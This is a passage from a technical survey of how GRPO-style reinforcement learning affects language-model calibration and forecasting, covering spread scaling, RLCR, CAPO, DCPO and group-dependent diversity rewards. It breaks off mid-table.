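The two standard deviations depend on the policy's current forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec compared three policies for an event with a 70% chance. The first policy's forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so σ₁ and σ₀ are equal and the best forecast is still 70%. The second policy's forecasts cluster around 70%, which makes σ₀ about twice σ₁ and raises the best forecast to 82%. The third policy's forecasts cluster near 98%, and the best forecast is about 99%. As the policy becomes more confident, the penalty for a miss shrinks further, which creates a feedback loop.

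RLOO and mean-centring avoid this problem because they only subtract a baseline from the reward. The problem comes from dividing by a quantity that depends on the outcome, as in Witkowski and colleagues' forecasting competitions. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch should be much safer, because one event's outcome hardly affects it, but neither of Bereket and Leskovec's experiments tested this.

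### Proofs, approximations and a conjecture

Bereket and Leskovec prove that, with mean-centring, the honest forecast has the highest expected advantage for any group size. Their formula for spread scaling is an approximation that assumes a large group and leaves out the link between the group's mean and its standard deviation, but they trained their language model with groups of only four.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that the formula holds in the limit of large groups. They also extend it to events with more than two outcomes. The extended formula divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to one. The proof assumes that every forecast in the group uses the same evidence and that the policy chooses among a finite set of forecasts. The theorem describes a single update and does not determine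 where training ends, because the favoured forecast moves as the policy changes.

The distortion can also make forecasts underconfident. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and rewards vary twice as much under the first outcome as under the other two. The favoured forecast is then 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter than the truth and wrongly ranks the second outcome as the most likely. Ye and colleagues prove that scaling sharpens the forecast if rewards vary less under more probable outcomes.

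With two outcomes, the favoured forecast can also be too cautious for a while. If the true probability is 70% but the policy's forecasts cluster tightly around 20%, the formula gives a favoured forecast of about 37%. The update still raises the policy's forecasts, and once they pass 50%, the favoured forecast is above 70%.

Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias when they calculated advantages for the Brier score, and they conjecture that other strictly proper scoring rules also lead to overconfidence. A simple calculation supports this for two outcomes. When the forecasts in a group are close together, the reward rises almost in a straight line with the forecast if the event occurs and falls almost in a straight line if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the steepness of both lines. A forecast that is z standard deviations above the group's average forecast then has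 an advantage of about +z or −z, which averages

$$p\,z \;-\; (1-p)\,z \;=\; (2p-1)\,z$$

For a true probability of 70%, this is 0.4z, so higher forecasts always do better, even when the group is already above 70%. The true probability affects only the direction and speed of the drift. The same reasoning applies to small groups, and to the log score, the Brier score and any other smooth proper rule whose reward keeps rising with the probability given to the actual outcome. It explains why forecasts in the simulated task ended at 1% and 99%, but explains less about policies whose forecasts remain widely spread.

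### Training on real events

Researchers training models to forecast world events saw the same overconfidence a few months before Bereket and Leskovec published their analysis. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting market. Each prompt included news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. The reward was the negative Brier score, so higher was better. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes.

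With GRPO and groups of four, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without spread scaling, the share was 7.9%. These figures measure how extreme the forecasts were, not how well calibrated they were, since some events really are almost certain. Turtel and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the difference as the later derivation, that overconfident forecasts usually bring small gains and occasionally large losses, and that dividing each question's rewards by their spread hides how large the losses are.

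The version without spread scaling had a different fault. Some answers switched between English and Chinese, and others broke off into fragments. Turtel and colleagues attribute such text to large, noisy datasets. They added penalties for gibberish, passages in other languages and missing explanations, along with 100,000 automatically generated questions. Both faults then became less common, and 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme tenths.

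They then tested the models on 1,265 later questions, counting a missing forecast as 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After GRPO without spread scaling | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| After ReMax, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The paper's version of ReMax subtracts a learned baseline and also does not divide by the spread of the rewards. The two trained models had about the same accuracy. Their calibration was also about the same, since the 95% confidence interval for the ReMax model's expected calibration error (ECE) runs from 0.041 to 0.082. Both were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model, but the market price was clearly more accurate than either.

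#### The same training with and without the division

Ye and colleagues ran a more direct test with GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched an archive of dated news articles, then gave a probability for each possible outcome of a Polymarket event. It trained on 1,028 events, in groups of 16 forecasts. One pair of runs used the Brier score as the reward, and another used the log score. The two runs in each pair differed only in spread scaling.

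After 39 training steps, each of the four models made 3,188 forecasts on later events. The Brier score here is the sum of the squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2. Answers without a usable forecast received a 2, the worst possible score.

| Reward in training | Spread scaling | Brier score | Log score | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
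| Brier | no | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier score was 0.731, so training with spread scaling made its forecasts worse. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, about as well as the two models trained with spread scaling.

Unusable answers explain part of the gap under the Brier reward. Excluding these answers reduces that gap from 0.090 to about 0.04, while the gap under the log reward stays at about 0.09. Ye and colleagues also compared only forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair. The models trained without scaling still had significantly better Brier and log scores, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Most of the difference came from calibration, and the scaled models were too confident.

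Each pair of runs used the same learning rate, so the scaled runs probably took larger steps. Larger steps alone would not explain why the simulated forecasts settled at the ends of the range, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation here. The experiment also goes beyond the theorem, because the model searches separately for each forecast, so forecasts in one group can be based on different articles.

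Ye and colleagues left out spread scaling in their main system. Training with the Brier reward improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 and 50.0% with the same search tools. To find the source of the improvement, they gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, and the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Articles found by the trained model improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. The market's forecasts were still better, with an average log score 0.40 higher.

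#### Open-ended questions

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, also dropped spread scaling, but they did so to stabilise updates when the rewards in a group differ very little. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model names one answer and states its confidence q that the answer is right. The reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so for any given answer the model maximises its expected reward by reporting its true confidence.

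Training on accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its average confidence-based score was negative, worse than if it had always stated zero confidence. When trained on the confidence-based score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, has an expected score of only 0.01, compared with 0 for "Unknown", so there was little incentive to guess. Adding 1 point for every right answer raises the guess's expected reward to 0.11 without changing which stated confidence is best. This reduced "Unknown" answers to about 4% and improved accuracy, while the confidence-based score remained equally good.

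The final model was better calibrated than before training, and its scores on new questions were competitive with those of much larger models. Chandak and colleagues did not compare training with and without spread scaling, so their results show only that training without it can produce good calibration.

The method did less well when Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air with newly generated questions. The Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their Polymarket test but improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on a second benchmark. The format may explain part of the poor result, because the model gave a confidence for only one outcome and Ye and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the others. The trained model also made fewer search tool calls, 8.3 per forecast instead of 12.4.

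*FutureWorld* (2026) may be a counterexample. It trains models on live questions with GRPO and a Brier reward, tracks the Brier score and ECE from day to day, and concludes that training improves forecasts. It cites the original version of GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards. If its runs kept that division, they would show that the overconfidence does not always appear, at least early in training.

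Another option is to correct the probabilities after training with a separate calibrator. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing this with training on proper scores, using the same data, model and computing budget. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulated task, a calibrator could replace every forecast of 99% with about 75%, which would bring the ECE close to zero. But the calibrator could not raise the AUC above 0.75, because the policy gives the same forecast to categories with very different rates.

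## Confidence in answers that are right or wrong

Spread scaling makes models overconfident about uncertain events. Models trained on mathematics problems, which have fixed answers, also become worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, even without spread scaling. Researchers disagree about whether this comes from the way advantages are computed or from the reward itself.

### Stated and implied confidence

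A model can state its confidence, for example by ending an answer with "90%". Its token probabilities also imply a confidence. The probability of the whole answer is a poor measure, because a 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ even if each token has a probability of 0.9. Researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead, or convert it to perplexity, where a lower value means more confidence. An average of −0.1 gives a perplexity of e^0.1, or about 1.11. Perplexity is not a probability of being right, so researchers can assess it with AUC but not with ECE.

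In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of confidence in Qwen3-8B before and after training it with GRPO on mathematics. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems. They used token probabilities to score the model's implied confidence between 0 and 1, so they could calculate its ECE.

| Confidence | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
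|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Implied | after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated | before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated | after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

The ECE improved because the model had been far too confident and its accuracy rose slightly closer to its confidence. The AUC fell for both kinds of confidence, and for stated confidence it ended close to chance.

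It is less clear that the model became more overconfident. Its average implied confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ma and colleagues also report an error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for implied confidence but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By their formula, it cannot exceed the ECE, but 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248, so they must have calculated it another way.

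### The argument from pairs of answers

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, blame the way GRPO computes advantages. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 problems, using eight answers per problem. Their version of GRPO subtracted the group mean without dividing by the spread and had no KL penalty. They calculated an AUC for each question from the perplexities of its answers, then averaged over questions.

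Accuracy rose during training while AUC fell. The same happened with GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token. After GRPO, the AUC on AIME 2025 was 0.63 for the smaller model and 0.54 for the larger one.

The explanation starts from the mean-centred update written as a sum over pairs of answers. If ℓ(y) is the average log-probability per token of answer y, the expected update is proportional to

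$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_1-r_2)\,(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(y_1)-\nabla_\theta\,\ell(y_2))\bigr]$$

For each pair of a right and a wrong answer, this update widens the gap t, which is the ℓ of the right answer minus the ℓ of the wrong one. AUC is the share of these pairs in which t is positive. Gradient methods cannot maximise this share directly, because a tiny change in t usually doesn't change which answer has the higher ℓ. Programs that train for AUC therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function φ(t) of the gap. GRPO's update amounts to using φ(t) = −t, which rewards a given increase in t equally, whichever answer has the higher ℓ.

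A worse ranking can score better on this linear surrogate. If three pairs each have a gap of 0.1, the right answer is always ahead and the AUC is 1. If the gaps are 1.4, −0.1 and −0.1, the AUC is one third, but the average gap is 0.4 instead of 0.1. Multiplying every ℓ by ten also multiplies the average gap by ten, but leaves the order of the answers, and so the AUC, unchanged. Statisticians call a surrogate consistent if minimizing its loss always maximizes AUC. Wang and colleagues prove that the linear surrogate is inconsistent. They conclude that GRPO's gradient is misaligned with calibration, and that this explains the decline.

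The theorem shows only that AUC is not guaranteed to improve. In the proof's counterexample, AUC stays constant no matter how far the loss falls. Each update also widens the average gap between the right and wrong answers in the sample, which on its own should help the ranking more often than it hurts.

The theorem also does not depend on comparing answers within a group. Every valid baseline gives the same average direction, so the sum over pairs describes them all. Wang and colleagues extend the result to every advantage computed from rewards alone. The link to perplexity, however, depends on the original GRPO's division by answer length. Without that division, the same algebra gives the gap in total log-probability.

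The decline must therefore have another cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy problems, which lowers the perplexity of both right and wrong answers. That would lower AUC only if the model's confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. The set of questions in the average may also change. A question has an AUC only if its sampled answers include both right and wrong ones, so questions that the policy learns to solve every time drop out of the average. If these questions had high AUCs, the average would fall even if no question's AUC had fallen.

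#### A logistic advantage

The proposed remedy, Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), replaces −t with log(1 + e^(−t/τ)). This surrogate is consistent, and its slope flattens once the right answer is well ahead. Up to a constant factor, the advantages become

$$A_i=\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} s\!\left(\frac{\ell_j-\ell_i}{\tau}\right)\ \text{if } i \text{ is right},\qquad A_i=-\sum_{j\ \text{right}} s\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\ell_j}{\tau}\right)\ \text{if } i \text{ is wrong}$$

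where s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and τ sets how quickly the slope flattens. The table applies this to a group of four answers with τ = 0.5, the value used for the larger model.

| Answer | Perplexity | Mean-centred advantage | CAPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | 1.22 | +0.50 | +0.62 |
| Right, hesitant | 2.23 | +0.50 | +1.13 |
| Wrong, confident | 1.35 | −0.50 | −1.18 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 2.72 | −0.50 | −0.57 |

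CAPO pushes hardest on the hesitant right answer and the confident wrong one, because these two are in the wrong order.

CAPO also masks out answers whose reward is probably misleading, based on their perplexity under the model before training. It treats right answers with a perplexity above 2.5 as lucky guesses, and wrong answers with a perplexity below 1.05 as sound reasoning with a small slip. Without this mask, the policy's outputs became steadily more random and accuracy stalled or fell. Adding the mask to plain GRPO did not improve its AUC.

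CAPO raised the AUC on AIME 2025 to 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger one, while its accuracy roughly matched or exceeded GRPO's. Better ranking also helps a program choose among several answers. Wang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, added up the confidence of those that reached the same result and picked the result with the highest total. With this method, the larger model solved 38.3% of the 60 problems in the two AIME sets when trained with CAPO and 33.3% with GRPO, a difference of three problems. When the models could decline to answer at low confidence, CAPO was more accurate than GRPO at the same share of questions answered.

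These gains show that training can improve the ranking while accuracy rises. They are weaker evidence about why the ranking got worse under GRPO, because an advantage that depends directly on confidence could improve it whatever the cause.

### A reward that pays for guessing

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trace overconfidence to the reward. A checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. The reward does not depend on stated confidence, so training gives the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

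The same reward can inflate implied confidence. Suppose answer X is right for 60% of a set of questions the policy cannot tell apart, and answer Y is right for the other 40%. The policy does best by always choosing X, as with the choice between two methods under pass@1. Training therefore pushes the probability of X towards 100%, which is 40 percentage points too high as a measure of confidence. This happens under any method that maximises expected accuracy, whichever valid baseline it uses.

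Ma and colleagues make a related argument, but they claim too much in their proof. A policy that spreads its probability over several right answers earns the same reward as one that puts it all on a single right answer, contrary to their claim that the highest possible accuracy requires a single answer. Full confidence is also justified when a policy is always right on a question. That confidence does harm when it carries over to new questions, which Ma and colleagues argue will happen with questions similar to those in training.

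#### Adding a Brier score

Damani and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the reward. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The best stated confidence q is provably the true chance of being right, and among answers with an honest q, the one most likely to be right earns the most. The log score would not work in place of the Brier score. With the log score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest q would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, which earns 0.

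They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
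|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none (untrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets | none (untrained model) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other datasets | right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward has the same scores as a model that always states 100% confidence. It is wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions, its ECE is 0.37, and its AUC is at chance. On the other datasets, it is no more accurate than the untrained model and is worse calibrated.

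In a second pair of runs, on 15,000 mathematics problems, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had an ECE of 0.26 and the model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, with almost the same accuracy. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, also had an ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUC than RLCR (0.78 against 0.67), but it requires running a second large model.

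#### Separating the causes

All of these runs used GRPO without spread scaling, with 32 answers per question. The overconfidence nearly disappeared on HotpotQA when only the reward and the instructions changed, so comparing answers within a group is not enough to cause it. The instructions mattered much less than the reward. RLCR also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The same request lowered the ECE of the model with the right-or-wrong reward only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of only 0.09 even without the analysis. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model also became overconfident when trained on accuracy alone, without spread scaling.

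The reverse test would keep the right-or-wrong reward and replace the group baseline with a critic. Bereket and Leskovec compared PPO with group methods, but they trained every model on the log score. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses PPO with a learned critic as a control for GRPO, but its reward also includes a calibration term. For indirect evidence, Damani and colleagues cite a 2019 study of machine translation and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 to show that reinforcement learning tends to damage calibration. Both appeared before GRPO, so the damage can occur without it. The evidence therefore suggests that the reward is the main cause, although a direct comparison of GRPO and PPO on right-or-wrong rewards would make the case much stronger.

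#### The cost in accuracy

RLCR's guarantee covers which answer is best but not how strongly training pushes the policy towards it. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right receives an average reward of p². Raising p from 10% to 20% therefore adds 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under the right-or-wrong reward, each increase adds 0.10. Chandak and colleagues' confidence-based score is the same reward as RLCR's, and the same weak incentive at low p led their model to answer "Unknown" so often.

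Ma and colleagues found this pattern on mathematics when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and compared it with a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence.

| Test | GRPO | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% |

RLCR did better on the three easier tests and worse on the two AIME sets, so its average was only 0.9 points lower. The AIME sets are small, so the size of those losses is uncertain. In programming, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7% on a hard benchmark and from 94.4% to 93.1% on an easy one, so the easy benchmark does not fit the pattern of gains on easier tests.

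Ma and colleagues explain the loss differently. They argue that when a model is overconfident, the gradient that raises accuracy opposes the one that improves calibration, because raising the probability of right answers also raises confidence. Their derivation treats the accuracy in the calibration error as fixed. But if a model is 80% confident and 50% accurate, raising its accuracy also narrows the gap between the two. This may be why ECE fell during their GRPO training.

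### Learning confidence from the group

A group of answers to one question also shows how often the policy gets that question right. Several methods published in 2026 use this information to train the policy's stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), computes two advantages for each response. The reasoning and the answer receive the usual GRPO advantage for correctness. The tokens that state the confidence receive an advantage based on how close that confidence is to a target, which is a weighted average of the group's success rate and the answer's own correctness. A badly stated confidence therefore no longer lowers the advantage given to sound reasoning. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy over the five mathematics sets with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. With a single combined advantage for the whole response, accuracy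 fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

DCPO scores confidence by its absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the success rate is 70%, the two parts of the target have equal weight, and the model cannot tell which of its answers are right, then the target is 85% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. Always stating 85% gives an average distance of 0.15, while stating the true 70% gives 0.21. A squared distance would make 70% the best report. The measured calibration is still good, perhaps because the model can partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

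#### Confidence values that the model rarely states

Training can only reinforce confidence values that the model sometimes states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. The policy gradient on each value is proportional to its probability, so training hardly changes the probability of rare values. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUC did not rise. The model moved probability among a few high values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on Minerva than on MATH500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

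The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers per question and replaces each stated confidence with the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, right answers get 80% and wrong ones get 30%, so the average confidence is still 60%. The fine-tuning data contain each confidence value equally often, and the model learns the reasoning only from right answers. On 16 benchmarks, starting from this model improved calibration and AUC for five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy.

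RLCR does sometimes improve AUC, however. Damani and colleagues saw it rise on HotpotQA, and in Ma and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.61 before training to 0.75 after RLCR.

#### Training without an answer key

Agreement within the group can replace the checker. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) treat the most common answer as right and set the target for each answer's stated confidence to the share of the group that gave that answer. If five of eight samples answer 12, the target for those five is 62.5%. *TTCL* computes separate advantages for correctness and confidence by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the spread.

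Using agreement among a policy's current samples as the training target could lead it to agree on a wrong answer and become certain of it. To slow that down, the targets come from a running average of earlier passes over the same questions. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AMC problems rose from 62.8% to 80.6%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.338 to 0.168. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, ECE fell from 0.906 to 0.352, but accuracy was still only 3.5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that the targets are nearly as good as true probabilities if agreement is close to the real chance of being right. That condition often doesn't hold for obscure facts.

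The method can also adapt confidence to a new subject. After training with RLCR on mathematics, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Further training on the unlabelled questions reduced the ECE to 0.290.

#### Declining to answer

Calibrated confidence lets a system withhold doubtful answers or check them again. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) train pairs of models. One model researches a question, then passes the other its answer and a probability that the answer is correct. They read this probability from the model's scores for two designated tokens, so an ordinary prediction loss can train it directly alongside the group-relative advantages. They report better accuracy and calibration for both models, and fewer errors among the answers delivered when the system withholds uncertain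 ones.

Another approach rewards the model for admitting uncertainty, but group comparison makes the size of this reward hard to control. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an admission of uncertainty 0.1. In a group with seven wrong answers and one admission, spread scaling gives the admission an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer would get, and would still do so if its reward were cut to 0.01. In a group with seven right answers and one admission, the admission gets −2.65, the same as a wrong answer would. The policy may then learn to give up on hard questions and guess on easy ones. *UCPO*, a 2026 paper on rewards for uncertainty, normalises definite and uncertain answers separately to remove this kind of bias. It also adjusts the uncertainty reward as the model improves and for each question's difficulty, and reports better calibration in mathematics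 and general tasks.

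## Rewards that depend on the other answers in the group

Zuo and colleagues' TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, 2025) rewards an answer for agreeing with the most common answer in its group. Most other methods with group-dependent rewards aim instead to keep the policy's answers varied. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, with a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO's objective does not distinguish ten different solutions from one solution repeated ten times. A group-dependent reward can favour the ten different solutions, but it breaks the assumption that makes subtracting the group average harmless.

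### Rewards for variety and for matching opinions

DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning) multiplies each answer's quality by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In one of their examples, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 1. If all four had a quality of 0.9, the rewards would be 0.6 for each joke with the shared pun and 0.9 for each of the others.

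Other rewards count answers instead of comparing meanings. GAPO, which Anschel and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, penalises an answer according to the share of the group that matches it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey, also describes DRA-GRPO, which estimates how crowded the group is around each answer and gives redundant answers a smaller reward.

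Counting also makes it possible to train a policy towards chosen proportions. Suppose 60% of a country's adults would answer yes to a survey question and 40% no. A model that simulates a random respondent should then say yes 60% of the time. Neither answer is wrong, so a checker has nothing to check. Gao and colleagues use the reward

$$r_i = 2\,t(y_i) - c_i$$

where t(y) is the target share of answer y and cᵢ is the fraction of the other answers in the group that match answer i. The average reward is highest when the policy's proportions equal the target.

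Giving the whole group a single score does not work with GRPO, because every answer then has the same reward and every advantage is zero, as Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) prove in *Sample What You Say*. They tried to avoid this by splitting 256 answers into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores, but the typical error on most of their training distributions did not fall. Even with a perfect policy, the 64 answers in a subgroup rarely match the target proportions exactly, so the subgroup's score partly penalises sampling noise.

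### The effect on the other answers' rewards

The baseline proof requires that the other answers' rewards not depend on the answer being evaluated. Suppose a group contains two copies of an answer with quality 0.8 and one different answer with quality 0.5. The reward is quality times (1 + 2D), where D is an answer's average distance from the other two, and the distance is 1 between different answers and 0 between copies. Each copy's reward is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the different answer's reward is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The mean is 1.57, so mean-centring makes the different answer less likely. But without the different answer, each copy's reward would be only 0.8, so its presence doubles their rewards, which raises the baseline and lowers its own advantage.

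Gao and colleagues turn this observation into an exact identity. Let own(y) be the average reward of an answer y when the policy draws the other G − 1 answers at random. Let ext(y) be the average total reward of those other answers when y is in their group. They call ext(y) the externality, the economic term for a side effect on others.

Write h for the gradient of log π(y | x). An answer's own reward contributes the average of own(y)h to the update. For another answer's reward rⱼ, the average of rⱼh depends only on the expected value of rⱼ given y. With an ordinary reward, this expected value is the same for every y, so the contribution is zero. With a group-dependent reward, it varies with y, and adding the contributions of all the other answers gives the average of ext(y)h. RLOO subtracts 1/(G − 1) of their total reward, so the average update per answer is

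$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathrm{own}(y)+\alpha\,\mathrm{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr],\qquad \alpha=-\frac{1}{G-1}$$

GRPO has the same α as RLOO, because mean-centring only multiplies the RLOO advantages by (G − 1)/G. Gao and colleagues leave out spread scaling in this analysis. REINFORCE has α = 0 if it uses no baseline or one that does not come from the group. PPO would also have α = 0 if its critic read only the prompt and the answer so far.

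To raise the group's total reward, the correct value is α = +1. Changing one answer's probability affects every reward in the group, and the gradient has to include all these effects. GRPO includes the effect on the other answers with the opposite sign.

### A zero-sum game

The same update can be viewed as a game in which each of G players produces one answer. Under GRPO, a player's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of the others. These payoffs add to zero, so no change in the answers can make all the players better off. Gao and colleagues prove that when training converges to a policy, that policy meets the first-order conditions for an equilibrium of this game.

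They call the game a tournament, although it matters how much higher one reward is than another, not just which is higher. The comparison reduces to rank only for groups of two with spread scaling, where the higher reward gets +1 and the lower gets −1 regardless of the gap.

In such a game, a player can gain by lowering the others' rewards, as workers in Lazear's model can by sabotaging one another. Under a diversity reward, an answer lowers another's reward by resembling it, so the training signal for variety also contains a term that favours copying.

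Gao and colleagues compare this to the evolution of spite, meaning behaviour that harms both others and oneself. They cite a 1988 paper by Schaffer on finite populations, where selection depends on how an individual does relative to the others. Suppose an act makes an animal lose one unit and one of its rivals lose three. In a population of two, the animal gains two units relative to its rival, so selection favours the act. In a population of 11, the other ten lose only 0.3 units on average, so the animal falls behind their average by 0.7. The group of sampled answers corresponds to the population, and harming others likewise matters most when the group is small.

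As G grows, α rises towards 0, so GRPO approaches REINFORCE. It never reaches α = +1, which corresponds to the group's total reward. A reward designer might reasonably want α = 0 or α = +1. With α = 0, each answer gets credit for its own reward while the others stay fixed. Gao and colleagues argue that no designer would want a negative α, and that the designers of most diversity methods intend α = +1 because they judge those methods by properties of a whole set of answers.

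### How much of a diversity bonus remains

Suppose that an answer's reward is its quality q plus a bonus for its average distance d from the others:

$$r_i = q(y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(y_i,y_j)$$

where λ sets the size of the bonus. Let D(y) now be the average distance between y and a random answer from the policy. The bonus adds λD(y) to the answer's own expected reward. Each of the other G − 1 answers also has one term that involves y, worth λD(y)/(G − 1) on average, and together these terms add another λD(y). The bonus therefore enters the update with weight 1 + α. This is 2 for the group's total reward, 1 for REINFORCE and (G − 2)/(G − 1) for GRPO.

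| Group size | Weight of the bonus under GRPO | Share of its weight in the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 6/7 | 3/7 |
| 16 | 14/15 | 7/15 |
| 64 | 62/63 | 31/63 |

With two answers, the bonus disappears because both receive the same amount. It also disappears from DARLING's kind of reward when the answers are equally good. In the earlier example of two answers with quality 0.8, each earns 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are copies. The advantages are zero in both cases, so neither pair changes the policy.

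If the two qualities differ, the first answer's advantage is

$$A_1 = \tfrac12\,(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d)$$

For qualities of 0.8 and 0.7 and λ = 2, the better answer gets +0.05 if the answers mean the same and +0.15 if they are completely different. So when the answers are completely different, the diversity term makes the policy shift away from the slightly worse one three times as fast, even though that answer would add variety. A larger λ strengthens this effect.

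Gao and colleagues tested the predictions on Qwen3.5-9B. They asked it to choose one of four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and added a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, with λ = 1. They could read the policy's exact probabilities from its scores for the four option letters. The table gives the predicted probabilities and the average reward per answer they imply.

| Method | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average reward |
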